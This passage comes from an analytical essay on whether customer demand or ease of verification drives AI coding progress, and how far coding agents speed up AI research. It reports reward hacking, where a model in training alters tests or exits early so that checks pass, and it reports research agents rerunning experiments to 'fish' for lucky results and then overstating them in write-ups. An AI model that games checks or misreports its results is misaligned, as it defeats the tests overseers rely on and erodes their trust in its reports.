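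OpenAI's research therefore now depends on investors, as Anthropic's did in 2025. Codex revenue matters mainly because it gives investors a reason to keep covering the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its spending, and less as a direct source of money. This makes OpenAI more exposed to a loss of investor confidence, especially as its annualised revenue barely grew in the autumn.

Google and Meta earn enough from advertising to pay for AI research even if nobody bought a coding agent, but even they are near the limit of what their current income allows. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. This total covers five quite different companies, all of which can borrow, so it doesn't mean that Google or Meta would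 run out of money. Part of the spending is on data centres that they rent to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so weaker sales of coding agents would eventually reduce some of the five companies' rental income.

Google and Meta can fund AI research from advertising, which limits how much the funding argument can explain. If businesses stopped paying for coding agents, Anthropic and OpenAI would have less to spend, but Google and Meta would lose less and might gain ground. They could take over chips that their rivals no longer wanted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half. Total research would probably still fall, because Google and Meta would feel less pressure to keep up, but the drop would be smaller than one would expect from Anthropic's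 accounts alone.

### What would remain without coding revenue

Any estimate requires guessing coding's share of Anthropic's revenue. Claude Code's 18% share in February 2026 is a low guess, because it leaves out customers who build their own coding agents on Claude, and an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth. A share of 50% is possible, since almost half of the agent actions on Anthropic's API were in software engineering, though the share of actions may differ from the share of revenue.

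The table applies different shares to the first half of 2026. It assumes that serving customers took a third of compute, that coding's share of that compute matched its share of revenue, and that research and all other costs stayed the same.

| Coding's share of revenue | Revenue lost | Serving compute saved | Operating cash flow left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | $2.9 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
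| 30% | $4.9 billion | $0.9 billion | About zero |
| 50% | $8.1 billion | $1.5 billion | −$2.7 billion |

In the first two cases, Anthropic could have done the same research without drawing on investors' money. In the third, it would have needed about $5.4 billion a year from them. The roughly $17 billion it had at the start of 2026 would have covered that gap for about three years without new investment, so losing coding revenue would not have forced the company to cut its existing research in the short run.

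These cases could be wrong in either direction. Some other costs, such as payments to cloud companies, would have fallen along with sales, which makes the table too pessimistic. But the calculation also leaves out any effect of coding on the rest of the business. In many firms, engineers probably adopted Claude first and other departments followed, so some of the remaining revenue might have disappeared too.

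The effect on later research would be larger. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, while coding agents were driving its growth, and signed most of its compute contracts expecting that growth to continue. You and Bye suggest that growth accelerated in 2026 because coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness around the end of 2025. Without that acceleration, the company would have had lower sales and a weaker case for investment. At 40 times sales, losing 18% to 50% of the past year's revenue of roughly $35 billion would remove about $250 billion to $700 billion from its valuation, and investors would be unlikely to pay that multiple for a company growing much more slowly.

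## Whether developers would focus on code without customer demand

Even a developer with plenty of money has to choose what to train its models to do. According to the direction version of premise 3, developers choose coding because businesses buy agents that finish software. But programs can check code with little effort, which makes coding unusually easy to train, and developers also want coding agents for their own research. If either reason would have been enough, developers would have concentrated on code regardless of what banks and retailers were willing to buy.

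### How a model learns from tests

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when an automatic check passes. Nobody has to show it a correct solution. For the online shop's receipt bug, one round of training would go like this:

1. The developer gives the model the bug report, a copy of the shop's code and some tools, and has it attempt the fix eight times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
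2. A program runs the shop's tests on the result of each attempt.
3. An attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any test fails.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts above the group's average become more likely and attempts below it become less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the group-relative advantage. If attempt *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

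*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the two passing attempts and lowers it for every token in the other six, but limits how much the model can change in one round.

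A passing attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts pass. The advantage would have been +2.65 if only one of the eight had passed, and +0.38 each if seven had. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups. Developers therefore need many tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and they have to replace them as the model improves.

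*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one version of its model, R1-Zero, mainly on problems whose answers a program could check, without first giving it worked solutions to copy. During this training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

### Long tasks and unattended work

The check covers only the finished result, so the score doesn't depend on how many steps an agent took, and nobody has to grade them. Nobody approves the agent's commands or answers its questions during training either, so it practises working unattended from the beginning. A developer that chose code only because it is easy to check would therefore get some of the autonomy that customers are supposed to be paying for.

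Long tasks make reinforcement learning slower and less precise. DeepSeek reported that it had not used the method much on software engineering tasks because they took so long to evaluate, and R1 was only slightly better at them than its predecessor. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev et al., 2025), published later the same year, describes applying the method to agents that edit code and run commands over many steps. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, rose from 20% to 39% without training it to imitate a stronger model.

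The loss of precision comes from giving one score to a long series of decisions. If an agent makes three pointless detours before fixing the receipt bug, the algorithm rewards the detours along with the fix. This tends to average out over many attempts, because detours also turn up in failures, but running that many attempts takes a lot of computing power.

### What tests miss

Suppose one of the two passing attempts didn't fix the receipts but changed the tests to accept the wrong date. It would get the same +1.73 as the real fix. Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, saw real examples of such cheating in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. One model in training learned to end the program early, so that the tests never ran and the system recorded a success. A developer can close each loophole it finds, but training is in effect a long search for anything the check will accept,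 so the check has to withstand attempts that nobody expected.

Tests written in good faith are also incomplete. Keles, a programmer who writes about verification, argues that the facts a machine checks depend on who chose them, and asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. The shop's tests may check the date on a receipt but not whether the next engineer can understand the code. In 2026 METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and found that the maintainers would have rejected about half.

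Developers know that code can pass tests without being good. According to a summary on traeai, Anthropic is training models in security, design quality and code review, none of which unit tests can confirm. It is much harder to check whether code is good than whether it runs. This matters when comparing ease of checking with customer demand as reasons to focus on code, because customers pay for good code.

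### Wei and Karpathy on verifiability

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), Jason Wei, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, whereas a scientific hypothesis can be quick to propose and slow to test. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to check, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

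Wei's five conditions for an easy check are an objective right answer, a result within seconds, the ability to check many attempts at once, low noise, and a graded score that can rank attempts. Code with tests meets the first condition fairly well and usually meets the next two. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how good the tests are. Code often fails the last condition, because a program that passes no tests may need only a one-character fix to pass them all.

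The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument that November, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Karpathy wrote that a model can practise a task only if someone can restart it, run it many times and reward each attempt automatically. A developer can do this with the shop's code, by copying it a thousand times and throwing away the failures, but not with angry customers.

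In the version that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy used this to explain why AI's abilities are so uneven. For tasks whose results can't be checked, models have to rely on what they gain from training on other tasks, or on weaker methods such as imitation. According to a 2026 talk relayed by Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, models that are superb at code and mathematics could still answer wrongly when asked whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away.

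According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, verification might prove harder than training the models. This is consistent with Wei's view that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. A competition problem, for example, is easy to mark once someone has written down the answer. But the preparation costs money, and a developer will pay for it where it expects a return. How easily code can be checked therefore depends partly on customer demand.

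Recent results fit the thesis fairly well. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It also notes that most attempts to measure progress towards self-improving AI use verifiable tasks. Anyone who relies on those measures could easily mistake progress on verifiable tasks for progress in general.

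But some easily checked tasks still give models trouble. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find trivial, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across four closely related questions, the average fell to 85.8%, and most of the wrong answers came from questions about images. A program can check a count of mugs as easily as it can test code. This makes training easier, but a developer still has to decide that the skill is worth training.

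### A developer with few customers

DeepSeek comes closest to testing what a developer does without business demand. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its research, and DeepSeek earned little from selling AI in its early years. Its first public model, released in November 2023, was a coding model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the company's focus on mathematics and code in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese publication Waves. He called them natural testing grounds for artificial general intelligence because, like the board game Go, they are closed systems in which a program can verify the result and a model might become very intelligent by teaching itself. He gave this reason, which is unrelated to corporate software budgets, six months before DeepSeek released R1 and more than six months before Anthropic released Claude Code.

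DeepSeek's example is strong evidence that developers would not have ignored code even without customers, but it has limits. DeepSeek was following American developers closely, and some of those had paying customers. It also released models rather than a coding agent comparable to Claude Code, so its example shows that a company without much demand will train on code, but not that it will build the permissions, logs and background features that let a bank leave a model running unattended.

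### What American developers have said

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core business plan, and this reading has some support elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic used the same phrase to name the last stage in a history of its own work. The earlier stages run from people writing all the code to agents delegating hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, dated "20XX?", agents can build and train models themselves, and customers don't appear in this or any earlier stage.

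Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November is more guarded. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that the company already uses AI to speed up its own research and has in the past been slow to notice how much faster the work was going. But Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible, and it is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control.

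As 凤凰网 notes, sceptics will point out that a prospectus is also partly a sales document. A company that wants a high share price has a reason to suggest that it is close to a self-improving model. The research may also have a partly commercial motive, since Mowshowitz reads the plan as Anthropic's way of keeping up with its rivals.

Statements from before AI coding products earned much revenue are better evidence, because sales can't have caused them. In July 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that would work on making other AI systems behave as intended. Such a researcher would have to write code and run experiments, so the goal required coding ability. But the goal was specific to safety research, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

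In 2023, when it had very little revenue, Anthropic told prospective investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained. The prediction makes most sense if better models help build their successors, but the reported passages don't mention code specifically.

Coding was already important to Anthropic's business by early 2025, although its revenue was small by later standards. Its annualised revenue was $1.4 billion in March, according to Big Technology, a technology newsletter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that most revenue came from selling access to its models, including to companies that built them into their own products. Press reports that year named two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, among its largest customers. Any statement Anthropic made in 2025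 about its motives for focusing on code therefore came after customer demand existed.

The clearest sign of customers changing a developer's direction came in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic said it had optimised the model somewhat less for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and had shifted towards "real-world tasks that better reflect how businesses actually use LLMs". Competition problems are easier to check than most business tasks, so in this case Anthropic moved away from the most checkable work to meet customer demand.

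OpenAI's statements also suggest both research and commercial reasons for focusing on code. In October 2025 Sam Altman set a target of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was cutting back side projects to concentrate on coding and business users. OpenAI already had a research reason to work on code, but competition for paying customers seems to have led it to move staff and attention towards that work.

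### Anthropic as its own customer

Claude Code began as an internal tool. Its creator, Boris Cherny, told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer in 2025 that Anthropic was unsure whether to release it, because it might have been worth more as a private advantage over competitors. Since Anthropic considered keeping the tool to itself, it can't have built it only for customers. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that Anthropic would have had a coding agent without customer demand.

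Anthropic itself benefited greatly from Claude's coding ability. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic also tests each new model on speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, a task very few of its customers would set. This suggests that Anthropic cares about the skill, since developers don't usually keep measuring things they don't care about, though training for it would be stronger evidence.

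*Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) offers a commercial reading of the same facts. In its account, the company originally bet on scaling, the idea that larger models trained with more computing power become generally useful. Software engineers then turned out to be the ideal market because they were the earliest adopters, especially inside Anthropic, and because some of what they build creates further sales. If an engineer uses Claude Code to write a trip planner that relies on Claude, Anthropic earns money first from the engineer and then from everyone who uses it to plan a trip.

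In Hobart's account, Anthropic's engineers were a convenient sample of the market. They used the product all day and could fix what annoyed them. A developer that built the same agent purely for research would have learned many of the same lessons, because it would have had the same staff. The research and sales motives are therefore very hard to separate by looking at products, though this is easier in kinds of work where only one applies.

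### Four kinds of work compared

If demand is what drives progress, AI should improve fastest where businesses pay the most. If checkability drives it, AI should improve fastest where a program can mark the answers, whether or not anyone pays. Four cases cover the combinations:

| Work | Business demand | Can a program check it? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Very strong, $34.0 billion a year | Mostly, given good tests | Very fast |
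| Mathematics | Little | Yes, with known answers or a proof checker | Very fast |
| Customer service | Strong, $2.7 billion a year for customer success | In part | Real, but hard to measure |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Almost none | No | Still below human level |

Mathematics is the most informative case. Very few businesses pay for theorems, yet the recent advances that Kelly and colleagues list include formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a machine-checked version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A field can therefore progress very quickly without many paying customers, as long as developers care about it and a program can check the work.

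Developers had other reasons to care about mathematics. Solving famous problems brings prestige and attracts talented staff. DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics and code together because both exercise general reasoning. Coding revenue may also have paid for some of the chips that American developers used to work on the theorems. Developers didn't need customers to ask for mathematics before working on it, but they might not have made as much progress if nobody had bought AI.

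Customer service has plenty of potential buyers. Multiplying the number of jobs by median pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 figures gives a US payroll of about $120 billion for customer service representatives and $225 billion for software developers. If AI spending followed payroll, businesses would spend about twice as much on AI for coding as on AI for customer service. Menlo estimates that they spend more than twelve times as much on coding as on customer success, so something other than payroll must explain most of the gap. The ease of checking code is a plausible explanation, though engineers' enthusiasm for new tools probably contributes too.

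The Swedish payments company Klarna shows why customer service is hard to check. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats, doing the work of 700 people and resolving requests in under two minutes instead of eleven. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had led to lower quality, and that Klarna was hiring people again. Klarna could easily measure how long chats took from the first day, but it took much longer to find out whether customers had got good help.

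Some customer-service work has a right answer. In 2024 Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, released τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model deals with a simulated customer and a program then checks the database, for example to see whether the model refunded the correct order. Leading models initially failed more than half of these tasks, but by late 2025 they solved most of them. Sierra had a commercial reason to create this check, so demand helped make the work checkable, and the two aren't competing explanations in this case.

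METR's updated tests included scoring philosophical arguments, a task with neither advantage. Models did worse than humans at it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A result from one date doesn't show how fast models are improving, and they may well be much better at this than they were in 2023. But the result is consistent with Wei's thesis.

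### What the comparison can prove

AI advanced quickly in both code and mathematics, which are both checkable, although demand is much greater for code. It advanced faster in code than in customer service, which also has many potential buyers but is harder to check. These comparisons suggest that checkability matters more than demand for how quickly a skill improves. They can't show how much demand added to progress in code, which is both checkable and in demand.

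The comparison is also biased in favour of checkability. People measure AI's progress mostly with tests that a program can mark, so they record less of the improvement in uncheckable work. Klarna's assistant, for example, may have become considerably more tactful without anyone recording it. The comparison also covers only four cases. A fifth, the task of counting mugs, is easy to check but has no demand, and including it would have weakened the pattern a little.

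Buyers and trainers may both be drawn to code because its results can be checked. Menlo Ventures attributes the concentration of spending to work whose results customers can verify. Kim, who writes about machine learning, distinguishes tasks that come with their own check, such as a coding task with its tests, from tasks that can be checked only with outside information, such as a competition problem for which someone already knows the answer. The shop's agent can run the tests again on the live bug, so the same tests that trained agents like it also help the shop trust the fix. If so, checkability caused both the agents' ability and the spending, and a correlation between the two is no evidence that the spending steered developers toward code.

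Menlo's explanation fits coding much better than it fits chatbots, the other large category, because no program can check most of what a chatbot writes. Parekh argues that office work outside coding is by far the larger market and has no equivalent of a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of its language. If developers had followed potential demand alone, they would have had good reason to put this market first. Some did sell to it, but their agents became useful for software sooner.

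None of this shows whether developers focus on code because it helps them automate AI research or because it is easy to check, since code for AI research is also easy to check. A better test is work that developers badly want automated but can't easily check, such as choosing a promising research direction. Newsroom America reports that success at this is ill-defined or slow to confirm, which makes reinforcement learning hard to apply, and models remain weaker at such judgement than at coding. Developers' wish to automate research evidently hasn't been enough to produce every skill that research requires.

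Without business customers, developers would probably still have trained their models heavily on code and built agents for their own use. Liang's reasons and the internal origin of Claude Code both support this. But developers would have had less reason to make agents good at working on other people's code, with its undocumented systems and awkward permissions. Anthropic shifted its emphasis toward this kind of work in early 2025. Nobody has estimated how many months of progress customer demand added, and the evidence here is too limited to support an estimate.

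### Usage data and ideas for tasks

Customers can also influence developers even when no one sets out to please them, because developers can train models on how customers use a product. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor trained the model that suggests an engineer's next edit, using engineers' decisions to accept or reject each suggestion as rewards. The model handled over 400 million requests a day.

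Its example gives the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance that the engineer accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor trained a model to make suggestions only when they have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The model made 21% fewer suggestions, and engineers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor has since also trained Composer, the model behind its agent, on live use.

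Users who accept or reject a model's code can judge qualities that tests miss, as when an engineer rejects code that works but is clumsy. An AI developer without users can't get this signal. But its quality depends on how carefully users review the work. Many users approve Claude Code's permission prompts without reading them, and a model rewarded for such approvals would learn very little about whether its actions were sensible. It might also learn to make changes that look good at a glance.

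Large businesses pay the most for coding agents but probably contribute the least training data. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it asked people with personal accounts, including those who used Claude Code through them, whether it could train on their sessions. The change did not apply to business accounts. Anthropic's commercial terms barred it from training on those customers' prompts and code unless they chose to share them, and OpenAI also excluded business data by default. Cursor has a privacy mode that keeps a customer's code out of training.

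Such terms don't stop a developer from learning what its customers find difficult. A bank can complain that the agent keeps breaking its sanctions check, and the developer can build a simulated bank with the same problem and train the agent on it. This is expensive, but developers are willing to pay for it. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks. With an environment that imitates an accounting program, a developer can train an agent on some accounting tasks as easily as on coding.

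Businesses therefore influence training more through the problems they describe than through the data they hand over. A developer could replace some of this input by learning from its own staff, who write code all day and can agree to let the company use their work. But it couldn't easily replace the variety of problems that customers bring. Anthropic's engineers mostly work on one company's fairly new software, and few have ever had to repair a forty-year-old payment system.

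## How far commercial coding ability carries over to AI research

An agent that can repair a bank's payment system can usually repair the program that trains a language model, since both are software. That is not enough to support Premise 4, because AI researchers also have to decide what to try and judge whether it worked, and few customers pay a coding agent to do either.

### The work in one experiment

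Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model learns faster when its training examples are ordered from easy to hard. The test takes several kinds of work, and commercial coding agents are much better at some than at others.

| Part of the work | In this example | What coding agents do now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Is the idea worth the chips it would use? | Suggest ideas, but people decide |
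| Designing the experiment | Which model size, which data, compared with what? | Often do it well if they have a clear score to improve |
| Writing the code | Sort the examples and feed them to the training program | Do nearly all of it |
| Running and debugging | Restart a job that crashed at three in the morning | Do most of it, with some help |
| Reading the results | Is a 1% improvement real or luck? | Do it unreliably |

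Researchers at OpenAI divide the work in much the same way. Their agents mostly write code, run evaluations, monitor training runs and repair research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. High-level planning is only a small part of the agents' work. Over six months, more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. In a risk assessment of four frontier developers, METR saw no sign that any company left its research priorities or budgets to agents, according to *rTaste* (2026), a study of research agents' judgement.

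Skill at writing and debugging code carries over almost automatically. An agent investigating a crashed training run reads the error, finds the cause, edits a file and restarts the job, as it did with the online shop's receipts. The main difference is how much a mistake can waste. A failed test at the shop takes up a few seconds, while a faulty training run can use thousands of dollars of computing time before anyone notices.

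### What Anthropic's code figures show

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. For September, it reported that Claude accounted for over 90% of its code contributions and that the volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average. The two multiples have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show how much output grew over the summer.

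These figures are good evidence that Anthropic's staff have handed over coding to AI, but a poor guide to how much faster the research goes, because extra code often adds little finished work. For the GitHub developers described earlier, AI multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3.

Kwa, a METR researcher, modelled what the eightfold figure implies for researchers' speed. A discussion of Kwa's post includes the example of an engineer who spends half their time coding. Even instant coding could only double this engineer's output, unless each line also needed less planning, checking and discussion. To produce eight times as much code, the engineer would have to cut this other work to a quarter or less per line, and to produce 45 times as much, to less than a twentieth. Some of that reduction is real efficiency, but part of it probably comes from writing code that matters less.

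### Longer tasks and better experiments

The time horizons that METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Opus 4.5, a leading model a year earlier, reached nearly five hours on an older set of tasks.

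Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a skilled person, long enough for the coding in many experiments, but the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR also assessed models' judgement by asking them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a skill between those two, choosing experiments for a fixed research question. It has eight new research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, implements it on a single chip and reports the results, and the model then proposes the next experiment. Each run has 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits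 with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

The main score compares how much chip time an expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123, including salary. Since December 2025, the scores of leading models have doubled about every three months.

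These results probably overstate the models' research ability somewhat. Each problem has a clear score that a program can calculate in minutes, which is rare in frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human experts could see their scores. The quality of the models' final results has also improved much more slowly than the models' efficiency. Relative to the experts, it has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

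Models were also worse than people at recognising when a better score was due to luck. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. The test shows that a model can beat an expert on well-specified problems by combining and adapting known methods, but it doesn't show that people are more inventive.

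In a side experiment that bears directly on premise 4, Jaffe and Sherburn gave the whole job to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, a product businesses can buy. It designed the experiments, wrote the code and ran it. It scored 0.80 (interval 0.38 to 1.80), about the same as when Opus 4.8 only proposed experiments. A commercial coding agent can therefore come fairly close to the best of a few experts at this kind of research, at least when the goal is clear.

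### Inventing a method and writing a paper

Agents do much worse when they have to find something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of improving an already trained model. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one developed by humans, unknown to either model, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

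Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). A researcher who gets such a report has to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

Epoch compared the models with a published success, but most human ideas for training methods fail too. An expert with the same chips and no hints might not have matched the published result either. But the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell short of that result, even though the human method was apparently in their training data, so having the right idea was evidently not the only difficulty.

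In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

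The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and recovered from almost every technical failure without help. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

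The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had started with, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and gave up when the first results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

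Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, so a poor harness probably didn't cause them.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports a more favourable result. An off-the-shelf coding agent chose its own questions and completed all five of its studies on a laptop. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference. But AI reviewers can be lenient, and one recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that Kirgis's human graders later rejected.

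### Why Anthropic's progress can double anyway

Although agents are this weak at independent research, METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR examined the company's work from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 staff.

The public evidence for this is an internal index that combines benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its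 models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that last estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment for the work and had the right to disclose how far its findings depended on redacted material, so its conclusion deserves more weight than a company's own statement. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

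An agent that fails at a six-day project can still save a researcher a lot of time. The researcher with the idea about sorting examples can give the coding to an agent in the morning, look at the first results in the evening and notice that the dataset is too small. Kirgis's agents had nobody to point that out on the first day. Both tests of independent research also used older models than those Anthropic's staff had by the autumn.

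The studies also measure progress on different kinds of work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the recent acceleration across several measures of AI capability was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If models improved twice as fast only at checkable work, METR's index could still show a doubling.

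How much this matters for premise 4 depends on what drives frontier progress. If progress comes mostly from thousands of small improvements to measurable scores, today's coding agents can already do much of the work. If it depends on occasional new ideas, the acceleration should fade once developers have used up the easy improvements. Kirgis and colleagues write that they don't know how much of frontier development is open-ended research, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

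### How chips limit the speed-up

Agents can make engineering much faster, but experiments still take time on chips. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for engineering and five waiting for experiments to run. If agents do the engineering ten times as fast, that part shrinks to half a day, and the project takes 5.5 days. A tenfold gain in engineering has made the whole project 1.8 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how the time was divided to begin with:

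| Engineering's share of the original time | Whole project if engineering is ten times as fast | Whole project if engineering takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times as fast | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

This calculation assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments. With more engineering effort available, they could catch bugs before a run, try ideas on smaller models first and choose their experiments more carefully. Opus 5.5's score of 2.3 in TasteVal means it needed less than half the chip time of the best human to reach the same result. So engineering can replace some, but not all, computing power.

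Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that allows for this:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes both human and AI work. Ten times the labour with the same chips gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. The two methods therefore give a range of roughly 2 to 3.5 times the progress for a tenfold gain when engineering starts out as about half the work.

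Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, starting from METR's doubling and estimating the labour it would require. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, a threefold gain with no extra chips takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty and for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra very roughly estimates that it would take ten times the labour.

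Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from its internal models, close to Cotra's figure. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Cotra's estimate depends on assumptions about how labour and computing power combine, and METR's first productivity trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. Cotra works at METR, although not on the Anthropic assessment.

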